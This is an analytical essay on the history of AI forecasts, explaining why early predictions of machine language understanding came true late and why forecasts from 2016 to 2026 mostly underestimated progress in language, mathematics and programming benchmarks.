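Some early optimism was real. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, all six forecasts from before 1980 expected a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of that would be

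0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

But six people who chose to publish don't represent the field, and the 67 researchers surveyed in 1972 were less optimistic. Experts have also been too pessimistic about what machines could do with language. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen", and the designers of the Winograd schemas thought statistics about words could not solve them. So the failures that need explaining are those of particular projects, such as Lenat's and Japan's Fifth Generation, which had plans and money but whose language goals were met years or decades late.

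### Knowledge that people cannot write down

One explanation is that reading depends on knowledge people have but can't put into words. Dreyfus had argued something like this in 1965, and the failures of expert systems in the 1980s supported it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how these programs broke down in situations their builders hadn't foreseen. The specialists who supplied the rules also relied on common sense, but they did so unconsciously and never mentioned it.

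Language researchers collected pairs of similar sentences to show that nobody could write simple rules for working out their grammar. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, recalls one pair credited to Anthony Oettinger, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To see that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, a program has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't, which no specialist would think to list as a fact about insects. In 1977 the linguist Yorick Wilks observed that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasized the role of knowledge, and the usual way to supply that knowledge was to write it into the program.

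Cyc is the best evidence for this explanation and also a problem for it. Its staff left out the connection between hunger and starvation, though they could have typed it in a minute. Much of common sense consists of facts that are easy to state once somebody notices they are missing, but there are too many for anyone to notice them all.

Language models learned about fruit flies and suitcases from ordinary text, so people had written much of this knowledge down, without meaning to, in sentences about other things. But they couldn't produce it on request as a complete list of rules. The claim that people can't write down common sense has to be narrowed to this inability. The narrower claim accounts well for the 1990s, but by itself it doesn't explain why programs passed the tests in 2019. Readers who accepted the stronger claim, that common sense isn't in words at all, would have expected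 programs trained only on text to keep failing.

### Too little computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the early programs had failed mainly because their computers were too weak. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the necessary power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

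1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

AI researchers had far less computing power than Moravec estimated for the brain. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Researchers had started on the largest machines of the day and moved to cheaper ones as prices fell, until each had a workstation. In 1994, when Lenat's forecast fell due, a typical AI program ran at 30 MIPS, less than a three-millionth of Moravec's estimate.

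It reached 500 MIPS in 1998, doubling about once a year. If this had continued, AI programs would have had the full 100 million after another 17.6 years, since

500 × 2^17.6 ≈ 100 million

That gives a date of about 2016, three years before language models passed the tests. Moravec himself expected the same power in home computers before 2030.

The dates are close partly by luck, because the estimate of the brain's computing power is so uncertain. *Robot Predictions Evolution* explains that Moravec had already raised it tenfold since his 1988 book, after he began comparing the brain with the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 paper, counted signals between groups of brain cells and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. At one doubling a year, that would make the date almost seven years later. Passing an eighth-grade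 science exam also doesn't require everything a brain can do.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson noted that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these subjects because they saw that computing power was the limit there, and worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, a faster computer would not help with those problems. Cyc supports their view, since its staff typed in knowledge by hand and new hardware did not speed up that work.

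Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous computing power as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help anyone acquire that knowledge. Moravec answered only that he thought computing power determined the pace of progress in the circumstances of the time.

Hanson's question has a better answer now that language models exist. With more computing power, a program that learns from text can process more of it and adjust more internal numbers, so more power does produce more knowledge. Moravec had noticed an early form of this. He wrote that programs for reading printed letters relied on hand-made descriptions of letter shapes when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and learned unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. But his argument explains the success of 2019 only if programs learn, and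 a reader could accept his figures for the brain and still expect someone to write the knowledge in by hand.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019, the machine learning researcher Richard Sutton described a pattern he saw throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them, but after a while the program stops improving. Sutton wrote that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long ..." Eventually a general method that can use much more computing power, through search or learning, does far better.

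Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Speech is the most useful one here because engineers kept roughly the same method while their computers improved. In 1984 an IBM program could reliably transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. The team had struggled to find enough English text for training until it found 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for its defense in antitrust cases. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary home computer could take dictation. The success of Sphinx in the 1980s, which surprised Reddy, was an early example of Sutton's lesson.

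Sutton's essay appeared eight months before RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the Winograd schemas, so he did not choose his pattern to fit that result. That pattern closely fits Cyc, the rule-based entries in the Winograd contest, and the language models that overtook them.

Sutton's examples relied on human knowledge more than his essay suggests. Moravec mentions that Deep Blue used a large database of openings and endgames, and that grandmasters helped tune how it scored positions. Sutton himself says that vision networks keep some built-in assumptions, such as that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Language models depend heavily on human knowledge because people wrote the text they learn from. RoBERTa also trained on thousands of pronoun problems written by paid workers. For language, then, the lesson is that people should supply their knowledge as examples and let the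 program find the rules. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted the essay, agreed that Sutton's insight "keeps winning" but asked what its limits are (DeLong (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson*).

A bigger weakness is that "in the long run" gives no date. If Lenat had taken Sutton's advice in 1984 and built a program that learned from text, he would almost certainly still have missed his 1994 target. In 1986 researchers published a practical way to train neural networks with several layers. Its first prominent success was in reading handwritten digits, a task with only ten possible answers, and banks' cheque-reading machines began to use it in 1996. Mitchell writes that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on relatively simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems. Lenat's method explains why Cyc never learned to read, but we also need Moravec's argument to explain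 why no other program could read in 1994.

### Mistaken ideas about which tasks are hard

In a 2021 paper, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that four fallacies lead clever people to keep expecting too much of AI.

- People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy" and repeats a comparison by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims progress towards landing on the Moon.
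- They assume that what is easy for a person is easy for a machine. Seeing and walking feel effortless only because evolution has had a very long time to perfect them.
- They describe programs in words that assume success. In 1976 Drew McDermott advised a programmer who had named a routine "UNDERSTAND" to call it "G0034" instead, and then see whether anyone could be persuaded that it understood anything.
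- They think of intelligence as something the brain does alone, when it may depend on having a body and emotions.

The evidence for the first two mistakes is good. Dostert compared a six-rule program to the Wright brothers' first flights, and Bar-Hillel's colleagues thought translation was nearly finished because they had solved the easy parts first. Both mistakes help explain why people believed the forecasts.

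These explanations of past failures are less helpful for predicting what machines will do next. In 1960 Bar-Hillel used translation as his main example of a task that needs common sense. By 2021, after machines had improved at it, Mitchell listed translation among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for them, and conversation among the hardest. Conversation has since become easier for machines too, and many people now talk to chatbots every day. Explanations based on task difficulty can't correct a new forecast if researchers learn which tasks are hard only by watching machines fail at them.

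Her first fallacy has a similar problem. One of her examples is a description of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". Larger models of the same kind later passed the University of Tokyo's entrance exams, so in this case further steps did follow. The success of programs without bodies also counts against her fourth fallacy, at least as an explanation of why machines couldn't read.

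Mitchell could answer that these tests don't show understanding. She knew that machines had already beaten human scores on GLUE and other benchmarks, but she argued that such tests measure very limited versions of the skills they are named after and often let programs use shortcuts. A year later, she and David Krakauer made the same point using BERT's inflated score on short arguments. Her warning is a reason to infer less from a high score, but it doesn't explain why scores that had hardly risen above guessing in 2016 passed 90% three years later, since the shortcuts had been available all along.

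### Funding and publicity

Other explanations concern what forecasters gained by predicting an early date. Moravec, who saw this at first hand, recalled that researchers had promised too much to ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and delivered much less, Garvey reports. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". In the early 1970s, ARPA cut some contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

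A decade later, warning of Japanese competition was more effective than promising results. Edward Feigenbaum, who later wrote with Lenat about machines that learn by reading, praised Japan's Fifth Generation project as an invited speaker in Tokyo in 1981. He then toured American universities at his own expense to warn that the project would give Japan control of the computer industry. He later said his 1983 book on the subject had "a huge influence" on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year American programme that cost about a billion dollars. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, noted in a review of the book that Simon and Newell had claimed to be close to the same goals 25 years earlier.

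In 1997, speech researchers kept the pessimistic results of their survey to themselves after discussing how funding agencies might react. This is the clearest example of money influencing what the public heard.

Incentives can explain why optimistic dates became famous, but they explain Lenat's forecast less well. He seems to have believed his schedule, since he published intermediate targets that anyone could check, and in 1985 his team had written down the conditions under which it should rethink the project. The effect of incentives is also too small to account for his error. AI Impacts puts the bias from publication at less than a decade, while Lenat's date came about 25 years before language models did well on the tests. The two figures concern different kinds of forecast, so the comparison is rough, but the larger part of the gap must have come from the difficulty of the problem. Incentives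 to exaggerate in grant proposals also don't explain why machines got better at resolving pronouns in 2019.

### Which explanations fit both facts

| Explanation | Failure in the 1990s | Success by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge people can't write down | Explains why hand-written systems failed | Doesn't explain it, and in its strong form conflicts with it |
| Too little computing power | Explains why no method worked | Explains it only for programs that learn |
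| Human-designed knowledge in place of learning | Explains why Cyc failed, but not why learning programs couldn't read either | Explains it, given enough computing power and text |
| Mistaken ideas about which tasks are hard | Explains why people expected success | Doesn't explain it |
| Funding and publicity | Explains why early dates became well known | Doesn't explain it |

Moravec's and Sutton's explanations fit both facts only when combined. In 2018 a system of hand-written rules, which could run on modern computers and search the web, did little better than guessing on the Winograd test. It had far more computing power than anything Lenat could use in 1994, so power alone was not enough. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used roughly the same method, and neither had extra training on pronouns. GPT-3 was much larger and was trained on more text, and this additional computing and text raised the score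 by almost 18 points.

This is not a controlled experiment, because the models of 2019 also used a new network design, the transformer, and could learn from the web. IBM's engineers, by contrast, had been glad to find 100 million words in legal papers. Neither Moravec nor Sutton gave the web much attention. Nobody has determined how much each of these factors contributed to the scores.

The combined explanation would not have given a forecaster in 1990 the right date either. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work and money, from progress by insight, which nobody can schedule. Moravec treated human-level AI as grind and forecast it by extending a hardware trend. Armstrong and Sotala warn that such a forecast is sound only if its author has shown that no new ideas are needed. Language understanding did need some, including the training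 method of 1986 and the transformer, and nobody could have predicted from a trend in MIPS when someone would think of them.

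## Forecasts that expected too little, 2016 to 2026

Forecasts of what machines could do with text and mathematics went from too optimistic to mostly too pessimistic after about 2016, with predicted dates that were too late and predicted scores that were too low. The later forecasts are also easier to check than Minsky's or Kurzweil's, because large groups of researchers began giving probabilities in surveys and contest organizers began paying forecasters for accuracy. The comparison with earlier decades is uneven, partly because Lenat was forecasting the success of his own project, while most later forecasters answered set questions about other people's work.

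### What machine learning researchers expected

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest surveys. For the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), her team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Like the 1972 survey, this one covered ordinary members of the field, but her team also asked them how confident they were.

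Some respondents gave the years in which they thought a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible. Others received three fixed years and gave a probability for each. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so the published dates depend partly on the analysts' choices.

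In 2016 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and write a bestselling book by 2049. The translation date was about right if the standard is an amateur who is fluent in both languages. Essays came early, since by 2023 chatbots were writing them well enough to worry teachers. The researchers expected machines to do 20 of the 32 tasks on their list within ten years, so they were not pessimists.

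*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two further rounds of the survey. A task now counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, even if it chose not to. By the summer of 2022 language models had solved the Winograd schemas and written fluent prose, but the researchers surveyed had mostly not brought their dates forward. Of 18 tasks that the team compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the new rounds and 3 had earlier ones.

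Forecasts can reasonably move later, because each year a task remains undone rules out the earliest dates. But some of the new dates were later than the evidence justified. In 2022 the respondents expected a program to write simple Python code, given a specification and examples, in about 2027. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, they said 2025. Models could arguably do this by 2023 and clearly could by 2024. Few of the respondents were specialists in forecasting. In 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people.

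The surveys also included two questions about human-level AI: when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Replies | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates for tasks and occupations should be close together, yet in 2023 they were 69 years apart. The answers also depended on the question's format. Respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% date for every task 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. None of these dates can be taken at face value when a change of wording moves them so far. The shift from 2060 to 2047 is better evidence because the team asked the same question both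 times. It shows that one year of progress changed researchers' minds more than the previous six had.

Respondents also misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. In 2023 they expected a machine to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. A newer round in December 2024 drew over 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for solving an unsolved problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years early, although formal validation could take several years.

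### Steinhardt's contest on exams and mathematics

Survey forecasts about distant dates take decades to check, but in August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, set up a contest with annual deadlines. Professional forecasters on a platform called Hypermind predicted the best score any program would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. The benchmarks included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and MATH, a set of competition problems that a program has to answer without a list of choices.

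Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts with the first year's results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best program had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest opened. The forecasters expected programs to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt wrote at the time that even this pace surprised him. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person had told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what programs could do.

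The size of the error on MATH is partly an accident of timing. Google published its 50.3% on the day of the deadline, and the forecast would have looked much better if it had published a day later. But the forecasters were also too low on MMLU, and other evidence suggests that they had badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its members gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

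The platform was also partly to blame, because on some questions it limited how wide a range forecasters could give. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought this might have kept the MMLU result outside his range, but he did not use it to excuse his MATH forecast, which he called quite poor. Another reader suggested that forecasters should have looked at how scores on earlier benchmarks rose after publication. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted this advice was hindsight, but anyone could have checked those figures in 2021.

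In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. This evidence is anecdotal, since nobody had collected their forecasts beforehand.

### The 2022 tournament and the mathematics medal

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate forecasting) and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall.

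They were not equally accurate about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by more. These are the average chances they gave to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
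| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Longterm Wiki's account of the tournament also gives the averages in the last row. Both groups were least surprised by QuALITY, the test closest to ordinary reading, and most surprised by the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

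The usual way to mark a probability forecast is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. For the gold medal the two groups scored

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Specialists: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no machine had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the specialists 0.007. Being more confident than the specialists could therefore have improved the superforecasters' score by less than 0.01, but it worsened their score by 0.12.

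The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, then a forecaster who says p can expect an average score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the other is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. By the same formula, the superforecasters' 2.3% was the better forecast only if the true chance was below about 5.5%, halfway between the two groups' figures.

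A bad score on one question doesn't prove that a forecaster reasoned badly, because events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. Four such misses are stronger evidence of bad reasoning, but the same few models produced most of these results, so a forecaster who underestimated those models would get all four wrong. The table also lists only things that happened. A forecaster who gives low chances to many events will look bad on such a list even if most of those events never happen, so the score over all 38 questions is a fairer measure of general skill. That score is no reassurance about the superforecasters' AI forecasts, though, because their general skill did not help them there.

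### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored in October 2026

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared his own and other people's forecasts with progress since early 2025. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic.

Some of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which surveys experts and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd joined the panel in August 2025. Asked about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel expected.

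| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

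Todd underestimated AI even more on the Millennium Prize Problems, giving it a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Experts on the panel had given 10% to a weaker claim, that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help solve one by 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to forecast the progress in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

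On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for a similar event (Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024)). That date could still prove nearly right, even if the solution of September 2026 holds up. The question requires that an AI work on its own and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal, and a journal may take years to check a long proof.

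By 2026 some forecasts were out of date within weeks. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures progress by how many hours a human expert would need for the software tasks a model can finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest tasks that models completed with 80% success took an hour and a half. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. According to Todd, a model had reached three hours in April. METR published a new measurement, of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, before the survey closed.

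Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) also reports that one forecaster's January prediction of a similar measure already looked too cautious by early March. The superforecasters seem to have adjusted. In the April survey, they gave an even chance of eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

Todd's scorecard has limits. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them concern test scores and revenue, the two things that grew fastest. It also covers only eighteen months, so one unexpected speed-up would make nearly all the forecasts too low at once. Todd says this is roughly what happened. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

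### Forecasts that came too early

Many forecasts from the same decade expected too much, and the best-known were about self-driving cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but the company launched its first robotaxi service, a small one in Austin, only in June 2025. The machine learning researchers were more cautious. In 2016 they gave an even chance that machines could drive a truck better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and in 2022 and 2023 they moved that date later.

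Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because programs would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted his forecast about the job was wrong. Bolt takes this as a reason to doubt other warnings about AI. Hinton's mistake is a good reason to doubt forecasts about jobs, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of what a program can do with a scan or a text.

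Company leaders have named some very early dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, and Musk predicted artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) counts both as failures and adds that Musk had been promising it "within the next year" for several years. Amodei's forecast is harder to judge because he didn't specify whose code he meant. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. That would make many slightly early forecasts correct, but it wouldn't help one that is repeated year after year, as Musk's was.

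Leaders of AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful. For that reason, a reader commenting on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* recommended treating their statements as weak evidence and looking to surveys of experts and superforecasters instead. The reader was right about the incentives, but following the advice would have made a forecast worse on the measures that Todd later scored.

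Some forecasters without a company to promote were slightly early as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI speeding up its own development until it far surpassed people. Todd cites an estimate that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. However, he puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in September 2026 at about $65 billion, above the $38 billion the scenario gave for the largest company. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario also overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals, predicting three to nine months when the actual lead was two months at most.

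In November 2026, it began to look as if AI was speeding up its own development sooner than forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the estimate is right, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

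Some evidence also suggests that forecasters did not generally expect too little in the first half of the decade. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In Steinhardt's contest, programs also improved more slowly than forecast at recognising deliberately altered images. The forecasts that were much too low were mainly about language, mathematics and programming, and mainly for the years after 2021.

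### Why test scores can outrun the economy

Most forecasters who underestimated the test scores were right about the economy. Todd notes that he and the majority expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and there have been none.

A score can't rise in a straight line for ever, because it stops at 100%. It often rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose a program starts at 2% and its odds of answering correctly, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, triple every year:

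| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 6% | 16% | 36% | 62% | 83% |

After the first year, a forecaster sees a gain of about four percentage points. Adding four points a year gives about 21% for year 5, but the program scores 83% that year, even though its odds of answering correctly have grown at the same rate throughout. Todd says he made a version of this mistake by failing to see that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. When scores start low, large forecasting errors also tend to be underestimates. A program at 7% can beat a forecast by 80 points or more, but it can hardly fall short of one by more than a few.

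Nothing similar happens to a whole job when a program masters one part of it. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ k]

With half the work ten times as fast, this is

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

Even if a program did half of a job instantly, the whole job would only be twice as fast. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) similarly argue that gains in some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks hold it back. They studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, the scientists came back to clarify, check or revise the output, which takes time that a benchmark doesn't count.

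Tests also tend to use tasks with a definite answer that a computer can mark, and developers can train a model on many such tasks. A radiologist reads scans, but also decides which scan a patient needs and discusses the result with other doctors. Hinton based a forecast about the whole occupation on one part of that work. Grace and her colleagues avoided a related confusion in their surveys by telling respondents to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it.

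Revenue from AI also grew faster than superforecasters expected, so the record doesn't divide simply into fast progress on tests and slow change in the economy. Customers may start paying for AI long before they have reorganised their work around it, because a company can buy access for its staff in a day. Revenue of $100 billion a year is still small beside the output of the United States, which is about $30 trillion.

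## Arguments from this history about whether progress will stall

Some people conclude from the failed forecasts that present progress in AI will soon stop. Others reply that today's forecasters can extend measured trends, which Lenat could not do for reading. "Progress will stall" is also a forecast, and without a date and a criterion it is as hard to judge as Simon's "visible future". One usable criterion is the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which for years doubled about every seven months. If that length failed to double in a year, most people would agree that progress on that kind of work had stalled. Most of the best-known sceptics have not offered such a criterion, and some of them are addressing a different question.

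### The case for a stall

The simplest argument that progress will stall is that impressive early results in AI have often come just before a plateau. Dostert's program never handled ordinary articles, and expert systems failed outside their subjects. AAAI (2025) writes in a report on the future of AI research that the field went through several "winters" because it had promised too much.

In each case, though, it was a particular method that stopped improving. Aristo's score hardly moved between 2017 and 2018, and a year later a different method added 18 points. Other methods lasted much longer. Faster search kept improving chess programs until one beat the champion, and speech engineers worked for decades with the kind of model Sphinx used. Past plateaus are a reason to look for the weakness that might stop language models, but we can't tell from them when that would happen or how soon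 another method would take over.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in *Nautilus*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that larger models still lacked genuine comprehension and that researchers would have to combine them with symbolic AI. As a prediction about test scores, the title soon proved wrong, since Google made its large gain on the MATH problems less than four months later. His 2025 dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics also proved wrong. His claim about comprehension is harder to test because researchers still disagree about what comprehension is.

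In 2022 Marcus also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five predictions for 2029. One was that no AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motives. Another was that none would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. ChatGPT's marks on the University of Tokyo's written exams suggest that the prediction about novels will fail, though an exam passage is much shorter than a novel. Whether the prediction about code fails depends on how strictly "reliably" is interpreted. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes AI agents that have written a web browser and a compiler, either of which would take a person weeks or months, but says they didn't do it perfectly.

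### The AAAI survey

People who expect a stall often cite a survey that AAAI ran for its 2025 report, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The TechSpot article *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* presented this as the view of 475 AI researchers. About a fifth of the 475 were students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and only 19% worked in corporate research, where the largest models are built. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots, so the 76% is probably a percentage of only part of the sample.

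The survey question set no deadline, so nobody can mark the answer wrong. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, because companies keep changing how they train their models. The survey is reasonable evidence that many academics in early 2025 expected AGI to need new ideas, but weak evidence that progress would soon slow.

Two other parts of the report repeat views that have been wrong before. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The chapter on robots says text "does not contain the implicit mundane knowledge" that people share as common sense, and that a machine can get this knowledge only by interacting with the world. Lenat and the designers of the Winograd schemas had similar doubts about text, and language models proved them wrong. The respondents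 may be right about general intelligence, but their field has a poor record on this point.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a more careful argument that does not require AI to stop improving. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they distinguish inventing methods from building applications and from adopting them, each of which happens at its own speed. They expect the economic and social effects to take decades, with the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators set the pace there. They also argue that exam scores measure how far a method has advanced but are weak evidence of how useful it will be in a job.

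Their economic prediction has held so far, since Todd found no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. But the prediction covers decades, and only a few years have passed. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The early economic figures fit both views, so they can't settle the dispute.

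Narayanan and Kapoor have also criticised some of the people who agree with them. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the model disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called the surge strange and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product changed their view of the whole trend.

The length of the tasks that models could complete grew faster in 2025 than in earlier years, even as doubts about progress spread. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that it was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Late in 2025 the investment firm Sequoia, in *AI in 2026*, described a new consensus that AGI would not arrive before the 2030s. The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number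 of researchers saw language models as a dead end.

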